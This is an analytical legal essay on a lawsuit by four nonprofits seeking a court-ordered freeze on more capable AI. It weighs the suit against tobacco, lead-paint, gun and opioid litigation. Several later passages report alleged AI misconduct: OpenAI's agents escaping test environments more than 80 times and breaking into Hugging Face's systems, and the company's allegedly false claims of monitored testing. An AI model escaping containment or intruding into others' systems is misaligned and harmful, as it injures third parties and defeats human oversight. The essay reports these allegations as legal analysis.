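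The judge could define capability by danger, which is closer to what the plaintiffs fear, and have each model tested on skills such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons or doing AI research without supervision. Birch's ten points would then be of little use to the judge, since they might have come from harmless improvements in mathematics. A neutral expert would need to run the tests, under a rule about settings such as computing time.

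The word "develop" raises a deeper problem, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model is until after at least part of its training. A company that trained one in good faith could breach the order before it had anything to measure. A limit on the computing power used in training would avoid this, since the company knows the amount in advance and an inspector can check it. SB 53 already uses such a figure, 10²⁶ computing operations, to define a frontier model. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a cap would only slow progress. It would also stop a large training run meant to produce a safer model of equal ability. A judge might combine a computing limit with regular tests during training and a duty to stop when results exceed a set threshold. Such an order would begin to resemble a regulator's rulebook, and the companies would cite *Alvarado*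 again.

If a judge ordered a freeze, the companies would appeal at once, and California procedure would briefly favour the plaintiffs. An appeal there automatically suspends an injunction that requires action, but generally not one that prohibits it. An order not to build more capable AI looks like a prohibition, so it would stay in force unless a court agreed to suspend it. The companies would argue that the order requires action because they would have to shut down a training run in progress, and they would ask the appeals court for an emergency suspension in case that argument failed.

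## Tobacco: from lost cases to a national settlement

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in 1954, and the companies paid them nothing for the next forty years. But by the end of 1998, the companies had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and give up much of their advertising. One suit during this period was a private claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where the freeze suit is now pending. The company eventually dropped the practice the plaintiff had complained about.

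### Why smokers' suits failed

Individual smokers and their families sued tobacco companies in two waves, which Douglas, Davis and Beasley date to 1954–1973 and 1983–1992 in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*. By a widely repeated count, 813 claims were filed between 1954 and 1994, and 23 of them reached trial. Douglas and colleagues found only one verdict for a plaintiff across both waves, and an appeals court reversed it.

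The companies' main defence was that smokers had chosen the risk. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* quotes Murray Bring, a Philip Morris lawyer, as saying the fundamental issue was whether someone who had made "a voluntary choice" to smoke, knowing the alleged risks, should get damages for the illness that followed. Richard Daynard, a law professor who supported the smokers' suits, called this a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense". The companies told the public that nobody had proved cigarettes dangerous, then told juries that smokers should have known the risks. From 1966 Congress also required a health warning on every packet, so a smoker's lawyer had to explain why the client had ignored it.

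The companies also made it ruinously expensive to sue them. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) reports that they never offered to settle and tried to wear their opponents down. In an internal memo to colleagues, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, borrowed from General Patton and wrote that the company had won not by spending all its own money but "by making that other son of a bitch spend all" of his. Smokers' lawyers usually got paid only if they won, and few could afford years of work on a case that might bring in only one person's damages.

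The one verdict came in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, at 16, and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her lawyers had more money than their predecessors and obtained more of the companies' files. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found that Liggett should have warned her of the risks before 1966 and that its failure to do so contributed to her death. But the jury also found her more than half to blame, and the law review article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* explains that New Jersey law therefore ruled out damages for the missing warning. The jury still awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken an express warranty, a promise a seller makes about its product.

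Liggett never paid the award, which an appeals court set aside. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred the family from arguing that Liggett's advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but they could still sue over fraud and broken promises. That would have meant another trial, and the family dropped the case on 5 November 1992, after nine years, according to the encyclopedia article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*.

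The choice defence will help AI companies little, because the freeze plaintiffs mostly allege harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, did not invite OpenAI's agents into its systems. The cost of litigation is a more realistic danger for the plaintiffs, who are four nonprofits suing five very large companies. The early arguments about standing and the scope of the UCL are fairly cheap, but discovery and expert witnesses are expensive.

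### What changed in 1994

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ABC News programme accused cigarette makers of controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. Philip Morris sued ABC for libel, and the network eventually apologised for saying that the industry "spiked" its cigarettes. By then the public had better evidence, because a paralegal had copied internal papers belonging to Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, and some had reached Congress and the press. In a 1963 memo listed in PBS's timeline of the industry, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

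Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May. Its attorney general, Michael Moore, wanted them to repay what the state had spent treating smoking-related illness under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could hardly defend themselves by saying the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiff was a state. The sums at stake also attracted wealthy private lawyers, who pooled their money so that the companies could not easily outspend them. Mississippi's governor joined the industry in trying to stop the case, but they failed. When other states followed, the companies tried to move several of the suits to federal court, which the AI developers could now try too.

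Minnesota, which also sued in 1994, did the most to open the industry's files. Time's *Smoke Gets in Your Aye* reported that its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had 33 million pages of company papers by the start of jury selection in January 1998. The companies settled in May, near the end of the trial, on terms that ensured about 35 million pages would become public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*, they also accepted an injunction that barred them from targeting children and from conspiring to suppress research into smoking and health or the development of new products, such as a safer cigarette. The freeze plaintiffs seek nearly the reverse of that last term, a court order making competitors hold back new products.

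The documents helped individual smokers too. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that juries decided between 1995 and 2005, according to Douglas and colleagues. Some later lost on appeal, and only seven had collected any money by the end of that period, a total of $115 million. In the largest case, *Engle*, a Florida jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of sick smokers in 2000. The state's highest court threw out that award and broke up the class, but it let the members use many of the jury's findings in their own suits. Former class members won 71 of the 105 trials between 2009 and 2013, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a report by the US Surgeon General.

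Jurors in the tobacco cases were reacting to deception as much as to danger, which makes tobacco an awkward model for the freeze suit. Cigarette makers publicly denied dangers they knew about. AI executives have voiced their fears publicly, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding the risk. If discovery changes the freeze suit, it will probably be by revealing something more specific, such as a test result that a company played down or a safety warning from staff that managers overruled.

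### Public nuisance in the state suits

The states used many legal theories at once. Several states included public nuisance, the theory the freeze plaintiffs now rely on, but courts tested it very little. In *Texas v. American Tobacco* (1997), a federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim because he would not extend public nuisance beyond its roots in land disputes. He allowed other claims to continue, and Texas settled in January 1998 for about $15 billion. Mississippi had also alleged a nuisance, but it settled in July 1997, before trial.

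No appeals court decided whether the public nuisance theory was valid before the states settled with the industry. States that alleged public nuisance won enormous settlements, but lawyers therefore can't say that those claims were the reason. The one reasoned decision from Texas rejected the theory.

That decision does not bind a California judge, and the freeze plaintiffs have a better answer to it than Texas did, because California's definition of a nuisance does not require a connection to land. A company whose software breaks into someone else's servers also looks much more like a traditional nuisance than one whose cigarettes make a smoker ill at home.

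### The deal that needed Congress

On 20 June 1997 the companies and a large group of attorneys general announced a national agreement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, as the student newspaper the Daily Bruin (1997) and others reported. They would accept regulation by the FDA and pay for it. They would also end outdoor advertising and stop using cartoon characters and human figures such as the Marlboro Man, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997). In return the companies wanted protection from much litigation, including class actions and punitive damages for their past conduct.

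The agreement needed legislation, because a contract between states and companies cannot give a federal agency new powers or take away the rights of smokers who never signed it. Senator John McCain introduced a tougher version in Congress in 1998. According to HHS, the additions included $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control and penalties on the companies of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The bill also dropped most of the legal protection the companies had bargained for. They turned against it, and it failed in the Senate that June.

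The penalty for missing a target would have left the tobacco companies to work out how to cut youth smoking, which makes it an interesting model for AI. A court could similarly make an AI developer pay whenever one of its systems broke into a computer. But nobody can collect a penalty after the kind of catastrophe the freeze plaintiffs fear most, so they have a reason to insist on stopping the work beforehand.

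### The 1998 settlement

The attorneys general went back to negotiating and in November 1998 reached a smaller deal that did not need Congress, the Master Settlement Agreement. Forty-six states signed it. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The Supreme Court of California's *In re Tobacco Cases II* later put the payments to the 46 states at $206 billion. The usual estimate covers the first 25 years, but the payments continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco* puts the total, including the four separate deals, at $246 billion.

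The companies agreed not to target anyone under 18 in their marketing. They gave up cartoon characters, most outdoor advertising, advertisements on public transport and merchandise such as branded caps, and they accepted limits on free samples and sponsorship. They also shut down the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, and paid for a foundation to campaign against youth smoking. The settlement left out the FDA's new powers and the penalties for missing targets, and individual smokers could still sue.

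A court might never have been able to impose the marketing limits, but the companies agreed to them and waived any claim that the settlement violated the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. Massachusetts tried to go further in 1999 with rules against cigarette billboards near schools and playgrounds. The US Supreme Court struck those rules down in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), mainly because the federal labelling law overrode them. AI companies could also agree to restrictions that a judge would hesitate to order, which makes a settlement more plausible than a court-imposed freeze. However, the nonprofits have no damages claims to bargain with, whereas the states had enormous ones.

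States have had to police the agreement. California sued Reynolds over advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers. Reynolds eventually paid $11.4 million in penalties and promised not to advertise in magazines whose readership was at least 15 percent teenage, according to California Healthline's *R.J. Reynolds Settles Advertising Lawsuit for $11.4M in Penalties*. The rule against targeting young people was clear enough in principle, but the two sides litigated for years before they agreed on a numerical threshold for magazines. The term "more capable" would be at least as hard to define in a freeze on AI.

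Small manufacturers that had not signed the settlement had no payments to make and could undercut the large ones, so the states passed laws requiring non-signers to put money aside for possible future claims. Those laws reached foreign cigarettes because a state can control what shops within its borders sell. California's courts and legislature have no similar control over an AI laboratory in China, at least until it starts selling its model to Californians.

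### Joe Camel and the Unfair Competition Law

The tobacco case closest to the freeze suit was about Joe Camel, a cartoon character Reynolds had used to advertise Camel cigarettes since the late 1980s. In 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published research suggesting that the character appealed to children. That December Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued Reynolds and its advertising agencies under the UCL. She did not have to show that she had lost anything herself, because Proposition 64 was still more than a decade away.

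Her complaint alleged that Camel's share of teenage smokers had risen from 0.5 percent in 1988 to at least 25 percent in 1992, and annual sales to them from $6 million to $476 million. But her original legal theory covered only missing health warnings on promotional items such as mugs and matchbooks. After the US Supreme Court decided *Cipollone*, Reynolds argued that the federal labelling law blocked her claim, and the trial judge agreed. An appeals court revived the case by letting her argue instead that Reynolds was using the cartoon to encourage illegal sales to minors. The court considered such a campaign "unfair" because it undermined California's ban on selling cigarettes to children.

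The Supreme Court of California unanimously let the case go ahead in *Mangini v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1994). Federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes, and Reynolds argued that a rule against recruiting child smokers was obviously about health. The court noted that California had first banned cigarette sales to children in 1891, in a Penal Code chapter on offences against "good morals", long before anyone had linked smoking to lung cancer. It therefore concluded that the duty at issue was a general one not to encourage illegal sales.

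The freeze plaintiffs should be careful not to overstate this decision. Reynolds did not dispute in the appeals court or in its petition to the Supreme Court that targeting minors could violate the UCL, so the justices did not need to decide the point. They also said it was too early to consider what kind of injunction would be proper. A better precedent for basing a UCL claim on another law is *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), in which the same court allowed a private company to use the UCL against shops selling cigarettes to children, even though the Penal Code gave the company no right to sue.

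Once the claim could proceed, Mangini's lawyers obtained several million pages from Reynolds and its agencies. Two of those lawyers, Coughlin and Janecek, summarised the documents in *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini* (1998). In a 1974 presentation to the parent company's directors, for example, a marketing executive described people aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business". San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Jose and ten more counties joined the suit in May 1997, with a trial due that December. Reynolds then asked about settling, and the lawyers said they would settle if the company dropped the campaign.

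Reynolds did so that summer and signed a settlement on 5 September 1997. The company released its documents on youth marketing and paid the cities and counties $10 million, mainly for work against youth smoking. San Francisco's share was $1.5 million, according to the San Francisco Health Commission.

Mangini's suit was not the only reason for the retreat. The Federal Trade Commission had brought its own case against Joe Camel in May 1997, and the national deal announced in June would have banned the character anyway. Still, Reynolds acknowledged in the settlement that her suit was "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led it to drop the campaign. Given the millions of pages and the approaching trial, this is hard to dismiss as the kind of generous statement companies make in settlements. AlterNet's *This Settlement Could Be Hazardous to Your Health* (2000) quotes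 a remark that Moore made when Mississippi settled its Medicaid suit: "We can't kill Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man with our cases." Mangini's private suit, which had no damages claim of that size, helped to end the Joe Camel campaign.

In 2007 the Supreme Court of California overruled *Mangini* in a suit by people who had smoked as minors. *Lorillard* had made clear that concerns about youth smoking could not be separated from concerns about health, so the federal labelling law blocked the claim. The court did reaffirm that the UCL is a general law, which the federal law does not override on its face. Reynolds had abandoned Joe Camel under pressure from a legal theory that would have failed if the company had held out long enough.

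Mangini's suit offers the freeze plaintiffs some encouragement, because it shows that a suit can change what a company does even if its legal theory is wrong. But Mangini asked Reynolds only to give up an advertising campaign, and the company went on selling Camels. An AI developer might settle on similar terms by agreeing, for example, never to test hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. A freeze would be harder to accept, because the developer's whole business depends on its next model, far more than Reynolds's ever depended on the Joe Camel cartoon.

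### The federal racketeering case

The federal government brought its own civil suit in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime. The government sought repayment of federal health spending and the profits from decades of fraud, which it later put at $280 billion. The trial court dismissed the health spending claim in 2000. In 2005 an appeals court ruled out recovering the profits as well, reasoning that RICO lets a judge "prevent and restrain" violations and that taking away past profits does neither.

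Judge Gladys Kessler went ahead with the rest of the case. After a nine-month trial, she issued a decision of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. In the passages quoted by Douglas and colleagues, she found that the companies "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the effects of smoking. She also found that they had destroyed documents, had manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted, and were still breaking the law. She banned misleading terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about what smoking does and how they had deceived people.

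The government had also asked for a national programme, paid for by the companies, to help smokers quit, and for financial penalties if youth smoking did not fall. Kessler refused both because the appeals court had confined her to preventing future violations. The UCL sets a similar limit, though the freeze plaintiffs are better placed than the federal government was because they seek only to restrain future conduct. But even after finding that the tobacco companies had committed fraud for half a century, Kessler left them free to make and sell cigarettes.

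Carrying out the order took far longer than the trial. An appeals court suspended it within three months, then upheld most of it in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The two sides then fought over the wording of the corrective statements, which were a few paragraphs about the dangers of cigarettes. The companies began running them in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after Kessler's decision, and signs in shops did not appear until 2023. The AI companies could likewise spend years arguing over a definition of capability.

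### Effects on prices and smoking

The 1998 settlement first affected smokers through higher prices. Within days of the signing, the largest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet, when a packet cost a little over $2 in the shops. Economists usually find that a 10 percent price rise reduces cigarette consumption by around 4 percent, so a rise of about a fifth should have reduced it by roughly 8 percent. Americans smoked about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999, a fall of about 6 percent. That is close to the estimate, but consumption had already been declining, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the settlement.

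Teenage smoking fell sharply over the next few years. In a federal survey of high school students, the share who had smoked in the past month dropped from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003. Higher prices probably explain part of this, since teenagers have less money than adults. But several states also raised cigarette taxes during those years, and the foundation created by the settlement ran a national anti-smoking campaign aimed at young people.

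The change was smaller among adults. According to Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 24.7 percent in 1997 and just under 21 percent in 2005. More than four-fifths of that forty-year decline came before the national settlement. Rabin credits public information, smoke-free laws and taxes more than litigation. He doubts that the revelations about the industry directly persuaded many people to quit, because adult smoking stayed fairly flat afterward, but he thinks the revelations made it politically easier to raise taxes.

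His ranking may understate the lawsuits' effect, because the settlement worked much like a tax: the companies passed the payments on to smokers, some of whom cut down or quit. States could have used the money to reduce smoking further, but HHS notes that other observers saw the lack of sustained funding for tobacco control as the settlement's greatest disappointment. The AI plaintiffs cannot count on the same mechanism. Higher cigarette prices reduce harm because people smoke less, but raising the price of a chatbot would do little to stop its developer from training a stronger one.

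### Cigarettes stayed on sale

No American court stopped the sale of cigarettes in these years, despite verdicts in the billions of dollars and even though smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. After the settlement, the states had a financial reason to want sales to continue. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than thirty states then asked for a smaller bond, because a bankrupt company would stop making its settlement payments.

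The nonprofits want a freeze, not an end to AI sales. The nearest tobacco equivalent came from Congress. In 2009 lawmakers gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, partly using language from McCain's failed bill, and required companies to get permission before selling any tobacco product that was not on the market on 15 February 2007. The rule has a fixed baseline date, much like the one the nonprofits want, but a company can sell a newer product if it satisfies the regulator that the product meets the legal standard. Congress also specifically denied the FDA the power to ban cigarettes altogether.

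Attempts to go further have mostly been local. *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*, a history of proposed sales bans, mentions failed proposals in Westminster, Massachusetts, in 2014 and in Hawaii in 2019. The Beverly Hills city council voted in 2019 to end nearly all tobacco sales there.

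## Lead paint, guns and opioids: products as a public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a minor crime in medieval England. The Crown prosecuted people who blocked a highway or fouled a river, and the usual remedy was to make them clear it up. That works well against a factory, because the owner is still there and can stop the smoke. It works less easily for products such as paint or pistols, because the harm comes years after the company has sold them, often after someone else has done something careless or criminal.

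Lawyers began trying the theory on manufacturers in the 1980s, at first mostly for school boards that wanted asbestos companies to pay for removing insulation. They used it because ordinary claims over a harmful product expire after a few years, whereas in California no amount of time makes a public nuisance legal. A government suing on behalf of its public can also combine thousands of injuries in one case. Most judges rejected the theory. In *Tioga*, a 1993 asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance would become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

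Judges still disagree, mostly about control and about what counts as a public right. Some hold a company liable only if it controlled the product when the harm happened, which a manufacturer almost never does. Others ask whether the company helped create the problem. Some judges limit public rights to shared resources such as roads, rivers and air, but others include the safety of people's homes. California's courts have taken the broader view on both points, mainly because of a lawsuit over lead paint.

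### Lead paint in California

Santa Clara County started the case in 2000. By the trial, ten cities and counties, including San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles County, were suing together on behalf of the people of California. The United States had banned lead paint in 1978, but old paint was still crumbling off windows and doors, and small children were swallowing the dust.

A trial judge threw out the nuisance claim early on, but an appeals court revived it in 2006. According to Jones Day (2018), the law firm that defended Sherwin-Williams, the revived claim required the governments to prove that the companies actually knew of the hazard and did something far worse than sell a defective product. The appeals court compared such conduct to a solvent maker telling dry cleaners to dispose of their waste in a dangerous way.

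A judge heard the case without a jury in 2013. He cleared two companies and ordered the other three, Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and ConAgra, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. ConAgra, a food company, had inherited the liabilities of the paint maker Fuller. The three companies appealed on almost every point, so the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) is the state's most detailed guide to this kind of claim.

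The court considered what the companies *must* have known, and ruled out liability for what they merely should have found out. Sherwin-Williams's staff magazine called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" in 1900. In 1910 a lawyer for nearly all the country's paint makers attended a congressional hearing on a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead. In the 1930s the lead industry's trade association told its members that children were often getting poisoned by chewing painted toys, cradles and woodwork. The companies objected that nobody then understood the harm that tiny amounts of household dust could do. The court replied that it was enough for them to have known that lead paint indoors was a serious danger to children, even if they didn't know the exact mechanism.

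The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, told the California Supreme Court that this was hindsight. That argument has some merit for Fuller, because the court inferred most of what Fuller knew from what was common knowledge in the industry. It is weaker for Sherwin-Williams, which had written about the danger in print.

The companies also had to have promoted lead paint for use inside homes; making it, selling it and failing to warn about it were not enough. The appeals judges discounted many of the hundreds of advertisements they reviewed because the ads were for outdoor paint, did not identify the product as lead paint, or came from a hardware shop that the manufacturer had not paid. But in a 1931 brochure, Fuller told buyers to use its lead paint indoors. In 1929, National Lead gave children a paint book in which a cartoon boy recited, "This famous Dutch Boy Lead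 of mine / Can make this playroom fairly shine".

The evidence against Sherwin-Williams was thinner, mainly two 1904 newspaper advertisements and its contributions to a trade association campaign between 1937 and 1941. The Chamber complained that the ruling could expose any company that gives money to a trade group to liability. That seems a fair worry in general, but Sherwin-Williams had helped pay for a specific campaign to get more lead paint used on wood.

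That campaign mattered most for proving causation. The governments had to show that each company's promotion was a "substantial factor" in causing the hazard, a standard that even "a very minor force" meets if it really contributed. In 1938 the trade association persuaded manufacturers to put labels recommending white lead on 20 million window frames and doors, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that some painters took the advice. The governments did not have to prove whose paint was on any particular wall, because the companies were liable for the promotion. Each company was liable for the whole sum, since none had shown a sensible way to divide it.

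The companies did persuade the court to remove all homes built after 1950 from the judgment. The governments had no evidence that any of the three had promoted lead paint for interiors after that year, and the court refused to assume that older advertisements kept influencing people for another thirty years. In 2018 the trial court recalculated the fund at about $409 million.

The court readily rejected the remaining objections. The companies said that poison inside a private house harms only private people. The judges answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity. The companies also pointed to a 2001 bill that would have declared lead hazards a nuisance, but the court gave little weight to the legislature's failure to pass it. Section 3482 of the Civil Code says that nothing done under the "express authority of a statute" is a nuisance, but the court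 required the legislature to have authorised the very act that did the damage. The last two rulings would help the freeze plaintiffs against the safe harbour defence.

While fighting the judgment, the companies also backed a ballot measure that would have had California borrow $2 billion for clean-up and declare that lead paint was not a public nuisance. They withdrew it in June 2018. The People of the State of California's *Brief in Opposition* (2018) defended the ruling before the US Supreme Court as a case about misleading promotion, and the Court declined to hear the appeal that October. In July 2019, nineteen years after Santa Clara County first sued, the companies settled for $305 million, a little over a quarter of the original judgment.

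### Why Rhode Island went the other way

Mondaq's legal commentary *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment* slightly overstates the split when it says the ruling departed from the appellate courts of every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue. A Wisconsin appeals court had let Milwaukee take a similar claim to trial in 2005. But the top courts of Missouri and New Jersey had rejected such claims in 2007, and the best-known defeat for these claims came in Rhode Island.

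Rhode Island was the first state to sue the lead paint industry. The first trial ended without a verdict, but in 2006 a second jury found Sherwin-Williams, NL and a third company liable. The state estimated that cleanup would cost about $2.4 billion. The Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2008, saying the trial judge should have dismissed the case at the start. The court reasoned that a child's right not to be poisoned at home was very important but belonged to each child, not to the public in common, as the right to use a river does. It also reasoned that the companies could not stop the harm because they had lost control of the paint when they sold it, decades before it hurt anyone.

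The AI companies will like the Rhode Island decision, but its reasoning about control may not help them much. Most AI developers run their best models on computers they own or rent and can switch a model off whenever they choose, which makes them more like the factory owner than the paint maker. The control argument works better for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy and run the model.

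### Guns

A dozen California cities and counties sued gun manufacturers, distributors and dealers in 1999 under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, the same combination that the freeze plaintiffs use. The cities and counties alleged that the industry supplied dealers whose guns turned up at crime scenes unusually often, and did nothing about "straw" buyers who bought guns for people who could not legally own them. They did not claim that the guns were faulty. Robert Ricker, a former gun industry lobbyist, gave evidence for the cities that manufacturers knew about these problems and chose not to act.

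In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), the Court of Appeal upheld a pretrial judgment for the manufacturers. The cities had evidence that criminals got hold of guns and that manufacturers could have supervised dealers more closely, but no evidence that a particular company's way of selling had put guns into criminals' hands. The court required some link of this kind for both the nuisance and unfair competition claims, so the broader wording of the UCL did not help the cities.

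The judges in the lead paint case later wrote in a footnote that the gun case was different because the gunmakers, unlike the paint makers, had not promoted their products for a dangerous use. A trial judge in San Francisco should follow both decisions. But an appeal from San Francisco goes to the First District of the Court of Appeal, which decided the gun case. Its judges are free to disagree with the lead paint decision, which came from the Sixth District.

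Elsewhere the gun suits had mixed results. The top courts of Ohio and Indiana let cities' suits proceed, but a New York appeals court rejected the claim in *Spitzer v. Sturm, Ruger* (2003) because it feared that many similar claims against other industries would follow. The National Association of Manufacturers cited that decision fifteen years later in a brief supporting Sherwin-Williams.

Congress blocked most nuisance suits over guns in October 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act bars suits in state and federal courts against gun manufacturers and sellers over harm from someone else's criminal misuse of a gun. One exception covers a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation causes the harm. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), a federal appeals court held that California's general nuisance statutes do not count as such a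 law. The US Supreme Court applied the act in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit over guns that reached drug cartels. The Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers did more than fail to stop bad dealers.

AI developers have no such immunity, but they would have a strong reason to ask Congress for it if a court took the freeze suit seriously. The gun industry got its immunity within about seven years of the first city lawsuits.

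### Opioids

Thousands of local governments then brought nuisance claims against companies that made, distributed and dispensed opioid painkillers. Oklahoma was the first state to take a manufacturer to trial. It won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021. The majority wanted to limit nuisance to crimes and property disputes, and worried that a company might be liable forever for a lawful product it no longer controlled.

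That same month a judge in Orange County ruled against three large California counties and the city of Oakland, which sought as much as $50 billion from four manufacturers. This is probably the most useful opioid case to compare with the freeze suit, because the plaintiffs lost under California law, including the lead paint decision. They had shown that opioid prescriptions rose steeply and that addiction and deaths followed. But many of those prescriptions were medically appropriate, and the plaintiffs had not tried to separate them from those caused by misleading marketing. The judge would not treat the consequences of proper prescribing as a nuisance, however severe they were.

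San Francisco did better against Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, in August 2022. Federal judge Charles Breyer, also applying California law, found that Walgreens pharmacies in the city had dispensed more than 100 million opioid pills between 2006 and 2020 and had often failed to investigate suspicious prescriptions. Federal rules already required pharmacists to investigate such prescriptions, so San Francisco could point to a specific duty, show that Walgreens had neglected it and trace the pills to the city's streets. Walgreens settled the next year for $230 million.

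Rulings since then have not settled the matter. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of products, which removed the basis for an award of about $650 million to two counties. In August 2025 a Baltimore judge cut a jury's $266 million verdict against two drug distributors to about $52 million and denied the city any money for abatement. In October 2025, however, a federal appeals court revived a claim by Huntington, West Virginia, and its surrounding county, which a trial judge had rejected on the ground that nuisance did not cover opioid sales.

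The companies have nevertheless agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements nationwide. The law was so unpredictable, and the plaintiffs so numerous, that each company faced some chance of a ruinous judgment. Even a doubtful nuisance theory therefore gave the plaintiffs a lot of leverage in negotiations.

### The freeze suit under the same tests

To hold a company liable for public nuisance over a product that other people use, a plaintiff in California must now show that the company promoted a dangerous use of it, actually knew of the danger and was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The harm must affect a public right and be substantial and unreasonable, meaning that it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct. It must also be already happening, probable or imminent.

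The plaintiffs may not need to prove promotion for the July break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Courts look for promotion when someone other than the defendant applies the paint or prescribes the pill. If the plaintiffs rely on what customers do with AI, promotion would be harder to show, because none of the five companies advertises its models for breaking into hospitals. The plaintiffs might argue that selling an agent for unsupervised work implies that it is safe to leave alone, just as the court thought that recommending lead paint for playrooms implied it was safe there.

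The companies' public warnings make that argument harder to make, but they are not a defence to nuisance in general, because the claim does not depend on a failure to warn. The better evidence of misleading promotion concerns only OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure, monitored environments, when it was ignoring its own policies.

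**Knowledge** should be the plaintiffs' strongest element, at least for hacking. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The lead paint decision may also help against Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose systems are not part of the incidents described at the start of the complaint. If an industry's leaders must have known about a hazard that was common knowledge within it, then all five companies have known since at least this autumn that AI agents can escape test environments.

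Doctors had published many cases of poisoned children by the time the paint makers were advertising, but the AI executives' warnings of catastrophe are forecasts. An executive can make an honest, well-informed forecast without having actual knowledge of a hazard.

How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems is known, so the causal link is much closer than the one between a 1938 label and paint flaking off a window in 2013. But it connects only OpenAI to the victims of its agents. The paint makers were liable together partly because they had paid for the same campaign, whereas the AI companies are rivals that train and test separately. On the evidence so far, Meta's lawyers could cite the *Firearm Cases* and ask what connects Meta's conduct to any break-in.

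The Orange County opioid ruling raises another difficulty for the freeze plaintiffs. The opioid plaintiffs lost because they did not separate wrongful prescriptions from proper ones, and the freeze plaintiffs would have to separate careless testing from the work of making models more capable. If poor isolation caused the July attack, a more capable model tested in a sealed environment might have harmed nobody. The plaintiffs can reply that capability is part of the cause because more capable models are better at escaping. That is plausible, and they could support it with expert evidence, but they would need to do so for each company.

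**Present harm.** More than 17,000 California children had worrying levels of lead in their blood when the paint case went to trial. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a landowner who feared future flooding lost for failing to allege that the harm was "either probable or imminent". Unauthorised hacking by AI agents is more like the lead paint case, since it has happened repeatedly and could easily happen again.

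The loss of human control is closer to the flood. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' argument that the push for more autonomous systems could *eventually* lead to a permanent loss of control. Amodei put the chance of disaster at one in four and gave no date. That risk is frightening, but most judges would not call it probable. The plaintiffs can still cite a remark from the California Supreme Court, repeated in the lead paint decision, that judges have considerable discretion over which dangers are serious enough to abate. However, they would need a judge to use a great deal of that discretion.

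Improving AI models has obvious benefits, which also weigh against a freeze. To order one, a judge would have to find that the harm outweighs them. By contrast, a judge could easily find it unreasonable to run a test environment with a hole in it, because nobody benefits from that.

Governments won these cases, and they sought money to clean up the harm. San Francisco did not ask Judge Breyer to stop Walgreens from dispensing painkillers. The lead paint judgment covered deteriorating paint, painted windows and doors, and contaminated soil, but left undamaged paint on the walls. The appeals court relied on those limits when it rejected the argument that the trial judge had taken over the legislature's job. The plaintiffs seeking the AI freeze are private groups, which may have to show a special injury, and they want an order that extends well beyond the incidents they can prove.

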